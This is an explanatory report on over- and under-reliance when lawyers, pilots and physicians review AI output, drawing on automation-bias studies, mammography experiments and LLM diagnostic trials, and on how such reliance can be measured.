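# Over-reliance and under-reliance when professionals review AI-drafted documents

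## Why research predicts both too much and too little reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers first studied both in places like cockpits and control rooms, where a person supervises an automated system and can overrule it. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, have since brought the problem to desk work. They produce briefs, clinical notes and letters that a professional must check before signing, sending or filing them. Here, "AI draft" means any such text. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using these models rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and organisation-wide use was roughly 40% by 2026.

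A lawyer has to file a brief today, and a language model wrote the draft. The draft is twenty pages long, reads well and cites thirty cases. Any of them might be a fabricated authority, meaning a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. The lawyer has to sign the brief and is responsible for what it says.

Research on automation bias predicts that a professional reviewing an AI-drafted document will check it too little before signing. Research on algorithm aversion predicts that she will distrust the draft because a machine wrote it, and will rewrite paragraphs that were fine or refuse to use the draft at all. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) already noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often both under-use automated aids and rely on them too much.

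### The vocabulary

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking it oneself, even when other available information contradicts it. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it is usually right. The two overlap, but the lawyer's case illustrates the difference well enough. She is complacent if she stops opening citations because the first twenty-five checked out. She shows automation bias if she opens the twenty-sixth, sees that the court's holding was narrower than the draft says, and leaves the sentence unchanged because she assumes the tool is probably right.

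Algorithm aversion is rejecting or discounting an algorithm's output even though it is at least as accurate as the human alternative. This definition excludes sensible refusals, such as a lawyer's refusal to use a tool that keeps inventing cases. Some experiments have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person.

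Older research uses the terms misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

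Disuse often starts with a reasonable complaint. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare the problem is that the alarm is meant to detect. Suppose a citation checker flags every fake but also flags one in twenty sound citations. In a batch of 200 citations with one fake, it will raise about eleven flags, ten of them false. A lawyer who has investigated ten false flags may well turn the checker off.

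Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect it. A lawyer can distrust a draft and still sign it because a deadline is close. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), leaving about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. A survey in which lawyers call themselves sceptical is therefore weak evidence about how they review drafts.

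Calibration is the match between a person's confidence in a tool and the tool's accuracy on the task at hand. Lee and See call the two mismatches overtrust and distrust. They also describe functional specificity, the degree to which trust follows the capabilities of particular functions instead of the whole system. This matters a good deal for text because a model may be very good at tidying prose and bad at quoting judges, so one overall level of confidence in it will be wrong about at least one of those jobs.

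Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, item by item. Some earlier authors instead defined it as whichever pattern of reliance gave the best results overall, so if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, always deferring to the machine counts as appropriate. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is good enough when the machine's errors follow no pattern a person could recognise, because nobody can pick them out and the best policy is to follow whichever party is better on average. Judging case by case helps only where people can detect some of the errors. People can detect at least some errors in AI drafts, because anyone with access to a law library can look up whether a case exists.

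### Adopting a draft and reviewing it

The lawyer with the brief must decide whether to use an AI draft at all (the adoption decision) and, if so, whether each statement in it should stand (the review decision). People can rely on AI too much or too little in either decision. In adoption, for example, a firm relies too much if it buys a tool unfit for legal research, and too little if it bans one that would have produced good chronologies.

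Much of the apparent contradiction between the two predictions comes from confusing the decision to use an aid with the decision to act on a particular output. In the forecasting experiments that made algorithm aversion famous, people chose whether to use a model's forecasts. In the cockpit experiments on automation bias, the aid was already running, and people decided how to respond to particular readings and prompts. Parasuraman and Riley's terms follow a similar division. They define "use" as switching automation on or off, so disuse is largely a failure to switch it on, while misuse happens once it is running.

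A lawyer might avoid AI drafts for two years, start using them because the firm insists, and then approve nearly everything with little scrutiny. The same person would have relied on AI too little and later too much, consistent with both predictions. This is possible, but research has not yet established it. Aversion could also affect the review itself, if a lawyer strikes out a sound paragraph simply because AI wrote it.

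Often the professional who signs a document did not decide to adopt the AI tool that drafted it. Parasuraman and Riley call one version of this "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how it affects the people who remain responsible, who are left with whatever work the machine doesn't do. They think abuse encourages both misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (under-reliance).

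### Two meanings of "commission" and "omission"

The literature also uses the terms "commission" and "omission" in two ways. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, they describe errors by the *user*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, gives the standard definitions, in which people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice and errors of omission when they miss problems that the aid did not flag. Williams, writing about legal drafts, uses the same terms for faults in the *text*. A fabricated citation in the draft is an error of commission, and a controlling precedent missing from it is an error of omission.

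It is safer to use separate names for a reviewer's errors and a draft's faults. A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on wrong machine output, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A draft can contain a false statement or lack content it needs. False statements often lead to commission errors and missing content to omission errors, which is presumably how the usages blurred, but they can also lead to the opposite kind of error or result from one. If a lawyer's citation checker fails to flag a fake case and she misses it as a result, the brief contains a false statement, but her error is one of omission. If the checker wrongly flags a genuine precedent and she deletes it, she makes a commission error, and the brief now lacks content that was in the original draft.

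The two faults also take different work to find. Williams points out that a reviewer can check what is on the page against the record, but an omission leaves no sign on the page, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save.

### Why one acceptance figure cannot reveal bias

The share of machine-written statements that reviewers leave unchanged is the easiest number for a firm to collect, but it is nearly useless for detecting bias.

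Suppose a draft has 100 statements, 10 of them wrong. Reviewer A accepts 95 and rejects 5, of which 3 are wrong and 2 are sound. Reviewer B accepts 70 and rejects 30, of which 9 are wrong and 21 are sound. Each reviewer has a catch rate, which is the share of the draft's errors they find and correct, and a correct-acceptance rate, which is the share of its sound content they keep.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
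|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Catch rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Correct-acceptance rate | 88 of 90 (97.8%) | 69 of 90 (76.7%) |
| Errors left in | 7 | 1 |
| Sound statements needlessly rewritten | 2 | 21 |

Reviewers who accept 95 statements can differ widely in how many errors they catch. One could reject 5 statements, all wrong, for a catch rate of 50% and no wasted effort, while another could reject 5 good statements and catch nothing. The firm's log would show a 95% acceptance rate for both, and for Reviewer A. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case for yes-or-no decisions. When a tool is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, the final decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate.

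Combining the two rates into a single score does not help much either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations attached to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people showed no improvement in overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

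Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, uses these two rates to estimate separately how well a reviewer can tell wrong statements from sound ones (sensitivity, or d′) and how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting a statement (the criterion). Sensitivity is z(catch rate) − z(share of sound statements rejected), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is about 1.5 for Reviewer A and 2.0 for Reviewer B. B is more sensitive, but most of the difference in their catch rates comes from the criterion. If A kept the same sensitivity but rejected 23% of the sound statements, as B did, the model implies that A would catch nearly 8 of the 10 errors instead of 3.

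Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI advice can shift people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes, without significantly changing their overall accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present than those who worked without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the result is a reason to test whether expertise protects professionals, but it cannot settle the question.

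Schemmer and colleagues have a different objection to the two-rate measure. A person who rejects wrong advice may have recognized the error, or may already have held a different opinion. They therefore propose recording the person's own answer first, then showing the advice and seeing who changes their mind. They had 200 people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. When the AI gave no explanations, participants who had started out wrong switched to its correct advice only 30% of the time, and those who had started out right kept their answer against wrong advice 72% of the time. They kept their first answers strikingly often, given that they were right on only about 55% of the reviews when working alone, barely better than chance. This is some evidence of under-reliance at the point of review, though the experimenters told participants nothing specific about the AI's accuracy and had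 picked the reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them.

The remedy suits drafts poorly because a lawyer handed twenty finished pages has no earlier version of her own to compare. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions lack that independent first step. The catch rate and the correct-acceptance rate are more practical, provided someone knows where the errors are. An experimenter or a firm can therefore plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a document to measure how many the reviewers catch. Even then, the denominator in the example covers only what is on the page, so measuring how well a reviewer spots missing content requires a separate list of what the document should have contained.

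### Too much or too little, compared with what

Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" for accepting a larger share of a tool's output than the tool gets right, and "under-reliance" for accepting a smaller share. With a tool that is right on 90 of 100 statements, Reviewer A over-relies and Reviewer B under-relies. A correctly decides whether to keep or reject 91 statements, compared with 78 for B. Their algebra also implies that anyone who accepts less than 80% of such a tool's output will be less accurate than the tool alone.

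Yet B's brief reaches the court with one error and A's with seven. Overriding a right answer in a yes-or-no decision produces a wrong one, but a lawyer who rewrites a sound sentence usually ends up with another sound sentence and loses only time. Whether B's extra rewriting is worth the time depends on how much harm an error does. B leaves in 6 fewer errors than A and does 19 more needless rewrites, so B's approach is better if a missed error does more than 19/6, or about 3.2, times as much harm as a needless rewrite. A fabricated authority in a filed brief easily does that much harm, but an error in an exploratory memo that nobody outside the office will read may not. Williams accordingly argues for different error thresholds for the two kinds of document.

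This calculation also depends on the tool's accuracy. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that, in signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and how good or bad each outcome is. If a statement has probability *p* of being wrong, a missed error causes a loss of *c* and a needless rewrite causes a loss of *r*, the reviewer should reject the statement when *p* × *c* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *r*. If nobody has checked the statement, the reviewer should therefore reject it when a missed error is more than nine times as bad as a needless rewrite for a tool that errs once in ten, or more than 999 times as bad for one that errs once in a thousand. The tool's accuracy can also change how Reviewer A's habit of accepting 95 statements in 100 is classified, even if A does nothing differently. With a tool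 that is right 98 times in 100, the habit would be under-reliance by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition.

Neither over-reliance nor under-reliance is a fixed trait of a profession. Lee and See do report a study in which pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did, but they attribute the difference to long experience with such systems, which changes as the systems do. Individual disposition is also an unreliable guide. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A claim such as "lawyers over-rely on AI" therefore needs to specify the tool and the consequences of a mistake.

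Most of the laboratory work also cannot test this claim, because its participants were novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used novices.

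## Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

In 1999, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. Their participants were also novices, 80 undergraduates earning course credit, though people often cite the study as evidence about pilots.

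*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes the task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. Meanwhile, the student had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft's symbol passed a marked point on a map. After ten seconds a gauge returned to normal by itself, and the student could no longer respond. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press.

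The eight sessions lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which source to follow.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
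| Unannounced events missed | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 65% is the share of wrong directives that students followed. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them. Across both kinds of failure, the aided students caught about 47% of the aid's faults, and they responded correctly 94% of the time when it was right. They over-relied on the aid heavily and under-relied on it very little, at least once it was running and nobody could switch it off.

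Yet the aided students did better overall. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve it got wrong. The aid would have done more harm than good only if the errors it caused were at least 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevented. In the simulator, both kinds of error were wrong or missing button presses, so there is no reason to weight them differently, but errors in a brief are rarely equally serious.

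The students over-relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who guessed that it gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), but this doesn't establish that doubt led them to check the gauges. A student who watches the gauges will both notice more wrong directives and follow fewer. Commission errors correlated more strongly (r = 0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

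### Failing to look, or looking and disregarding

A student who followed a wrong directive might never have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the computer instead. To distinguish these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices between the two sources, with the reliability of each printed alongside. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable.

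Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look. On this account, a lawyer who opens a cited case and finds that its holding is narrower than the draft claims will usually fix the sentence, and the greater danger is that she never opens the case. The evidence is indirect, because choosing on paper with the percentages supplied is much easier than flying with a joystick.

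In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, students often preferred to act when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, particularly if acting carried little risk. This preference may have inflated the commission errors in the simulator, where following the aid generally meant pressing a button. Accepting a sentence in a draft means leaving it alone, so the same preference would instead make a reviewer edit more, including sentences that were fine.

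### The engine fire that pilots remembered

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials, fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. On one flight, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the alerting system gave a false engine-fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

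The pilots' memories help to explain the contradiction. Many recalled seeing several other indications of fire and used them to justify the shutdown, though none had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can work against pilots by leading them to see what they expect. It's hard to know whether the pilots misread the instruments at the time or misremembered them later. Either way, a reviewer's sincere memory of checking every citation is poor evidence that she did.

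The false-fire scenario had no comparison group flying without the alerting system, and shutting down an engine that may be burning can be sensible. In a separate study that Aviation Today describes, 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with traditional paper checklists.

In a later experiment that Mosier reports, pilots who met conflicting information took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, however, their searches were significantly less thorough, and they missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. A lawyer checking a brief on the afternoon it is due is under similar time pressure.

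### Steady reliability and the monitor's job

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied.

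This second result implies that complacency is partly a fairly sensible way of dividing limited attention. Someone with three things to do takes attention away from the one that has been going well. The experiment varied how steady the automation was, so it does not directly establish that people scrutinise a more accurate tool less. However, a tool that is nearly always right will also seem very steady.

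Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that people can't do the job of watching for rare abnormalities, because vigilance studies from around 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

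Bainbridge also argued that operators who suddenly take over when automation fails must act on minimal information. People who ran a plant by hand, by contrast, would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a lawyer who wrote her own brief has read the cases and remembers which ones she rejected and why. If she receives a finished draft, she has to build that knowledge while she reviews, or review without it. Strauch (2017), in another paper titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged that the issues Bainbridge raised remained unresolved after decades of research and many accident investigations.

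### A second crew member

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) tested whether adding a second person would reduce over-reliance on the aid. They found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong directives.

The experiment, which Skitka describes in more detail, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average they missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time, so a pair should have done much better than one person. A likely reason they didn't is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. But the co-pilots also had a page of multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. A parallel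 NASA study found that the bias persisted in crews of professional pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

The same experiment tested warnings. Students with ordinary instructions, which mentioned that they could verify directives, followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those told that they *must* verify followed 55%, which was not a reliable improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference either. Explaining automation bias, the errors it causes and how to prevent them lowered the figure to 43%. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them. A plausible reason is that a student given a wrong directive at least knows where to look, whereas a student gets no such cue when the aid misses an event, however well they understand automation bias.

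Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. In their account, complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring. A person can also look at the right instrument without taking in a contradictory reading. They found both problems in novices and experts. Practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The 43% is consistent with these findings, since explaining the bias reduced commission errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

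### From the cockpit to the page

Reviewing a document differs from monitoring a cockpit in ways that should help the reviewer. The text doesn't disappear after ten seconds, so a lawyer can reread a paragraph or return to it after lunch. She is also working through material instead of waiting for something to happen, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit shouldn't apply to her in its original form, though she may well get tired. And she can set aside two hours just for checking, which removes the competing tasks that seem to produce complacency.

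To check a directive, the students only had to glance at another part of the screen, and they still followed 65% of the wrong ones. To check a citation, a lawyer has to leave the draft, find the case and read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence. At five minutes each, thirty citations take two and a half hours, which may be more time than the tool saved. If people skip checks that take a second, they will probably skip ones that take five minutes. But the lawyer may be more careful than the students, who had little at stake, because she signs the brief and answers for it. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for their use of automation verified it more often and made fewer errors.

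Complacency after a run of correct output probably carries over to document review. A second reader who assumes that the first has checked is probably a weak safeguard there too. A second reader who works separately, without knowing what the first found, might do better, but the crew experiment did not test this.

Omission errors may be worse in document review. In the simulator, a gauge or the map still displayed an event when the aid failed to announce it, and students without the aid missed only 3% of these events. When a draft leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in the draft shows the reviewer that it is missing. The reviewer also tends to check whether the draft's arguments are right before considering which arguments it lacks.

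In both cockpits and document review, an error can look like a correct entry. Mosier recounts the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had set "–33", but in the active mode this meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. The two setups looked very much alike, and only someone who checked the mode could tell them apart. A fabricated citation is even harder to recognise by its appearance. It has party names, a volume number and a year, just as a real one does, so a reader has to search for it to find out whether it is real.

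An expert reader has an advantage over the students because she may know the field well enough to doubt a holding before she looks it up. That should help most with false statements about cases she knows, and least with an unfamiliar case that supports exactly what she expected the law to be. The latter situation is closest to that of the pilots who remembered a fire.

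## Physicians given wrong advice by AI

Radiologists have the training that Skitka's students lacked, and they can look at a mammogram for as long as they like. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they still follow wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide on the next step. The experimenters chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

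The radiologists fell into three groups. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each.

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
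| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists classified between two and three correctly on average. The very experienced radiologists classified between five and six correctly, more than twice as many, though that group had only five people. Experience made almost no difference to how often radiologists accepted correct suggestions. All three groups departed from nearly one in five correct suggestions, so the experiment also found under-reliance, although it is famous for showing over-reliance.

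If these rates held over the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70%. The inexperienced radiologists were also badly calibrated, giving median ratings of nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two for their own skill.

### What the ten correct suggestions were for

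In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) explains that the opening run of correct suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. Otherwise, a radiologist who saw a wrong category on the second mammogram might have ignored the system from then on, and the experiment would have measured her opinion of a bad tool. The opening run also makes the experiment resemble a common situation, in which users come to trust a tool somewhat before it fails.

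But every radiologist had the same good start, so the results cannot show how much it contributed. Measuring that would require a second group that saw errors from the beginning. Reading times fell during the session, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but growing familiarity with the task would explain this as well as growing complacency. Sánchez also warns against applying the figures to clinics, since the system was simulated. The experimenters made it fail on 30% of the later cases, and a real tool's errors may be rarer or easier to spot.

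A bigger limitation is that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group therefore combines any help from right suggestions with any harm from wrong ones. If these radiologists would have scored 50% on their own, help and harm would each account for about 30 points, but if they would have scored 80%, harm would account for the whole gap.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the tool, which marked suspicious regions. The test set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. Readers detected a median of 71% of these alone and 39% with the tool. The misses with the tool are omission errors, like those of the students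 whose monitoring aid gave no alert. Eye-tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when readers had the tool (0.44 against 0.47), which suggests that they searched a little less.

On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the same readers gave the all-clear to 21% alone and 39% with the tool. With the tool, they were therefore less likely to report cancer both where it marked nothing and where it raised a false alarm. A stricter criterion for reporting cancer would produce this pattern, and familiarity with the test set might too, because they always read the mammograms unaided first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little previous exposure to AI tools.

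Novices may handle false alarms less well than experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The two studies suggest that experience protects better against a false mark, which the reader can inspect, than against the AI's failure to mark something.

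### Wrong diagnoses in a chatbot's text

A language model gives fluent reasons for its diagnosis, unlike a BI-RADS category, which is only a label. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*) reports a trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested what happens when those reasons are wrong. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation on each, alongside their usual references.

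For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The trial's registration entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

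Physicians given AI recommendations without planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases without planted errors and 76.1% with them, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases and the harm fell only on the three with errors, the loss on those three was about 28 points in score and 37 in first-choice diagnosis. The averages also include physicians who never opened the advice. Consultation was voluntary, and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

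Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helped. A large effect remained even after 20 hours of training, which fits the limited benefit of instruction in Skitka's experiment. The trial also had no group without AI, so physicians with the flawed set may have done better or worse than they would have alone.

A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Physicians apparently knew enough to catch more of the errors but needed a cue about where to look.

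### GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could use it

In an earlier trial, physicians appear to have made too little use of good advice. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six challenging cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half had only the conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

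This is under-reliance in the review decision only if the physicians saw GPT-4's better answers and set them aside. Some may have, but the 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds and submitted with the full text of each case. The physicians had no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 with access had previously used such models less than once a month or never. A physician who typed in a single symptom, as if into a search engine, would have received a much less useful answer and would not have seen the better one.

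Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as an explanation and note that they did not require physicians to use the tool in any consistent way. Among physicians who used language models at least monthly, those with access scored 5 points higher than those without, while access made no difference for the rest. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence.

The scoring may have favoured the model too. The scoring grid gave at most two points for the final diagnosis and also rewarded written evidence for and against three possible diagnoses. A model fills in such a grid thoroughly in seconds, while the physicians with access to the model spent a median of nearly nine minutes on each case and may have written less than they knew. All this makes the trial better evidence that physicians used the tool poorly than that they rejected sound advice.

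The result also comes from an old model, GPT-4 as of late 2023. In a later trial by the same group, 92 physicians worked on five cases about patient management (choosing tests and treatments). NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, though they took longer.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) prescribed how 70 clinicians should work with the AI. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The gain supports the view that the physicians in the 2024 trial were held back more by not having a good way to use the tool than by unwillingness to use it.

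Yet physicians with AI tend not to outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of these trials, notes that neither the management trial nor Everett's showed that physicians with AI did better than the model by itself. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with the same finding. Meanwhile, the models have improved. In April 2026 *Science* published a study in which a language model outperformed physicians on a wide range of reasoning tasks, including emergency-room triage from real patient data, according to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*. Overriding a model without good reason therefore does more harm than it did in 2023.

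### Three ways of presenting a diagnosis

The form of a model's advice also affects how much physicians defer to it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

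| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's mistakes. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or almost no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which reduced under-reliance.

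Part of the 12.2 points also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

Radiologists given the list did worst when the advice was wrong, although the list offered the most alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five possibilities makes the list seem complete, so a radiologist stops considering a sixth. An AI-drafted brief with five well-organised arguments might similarly stop a lawyer from thinking of another.

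GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning. They rejected about 14 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases, but also 5 to 7 correct ones. Since they scored below the model's 80%, they must have found the right diagnosis for no more than about half of the wrong ones they rejected. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, just as a lawyer who deletes a fabricated authority has to find a real one.

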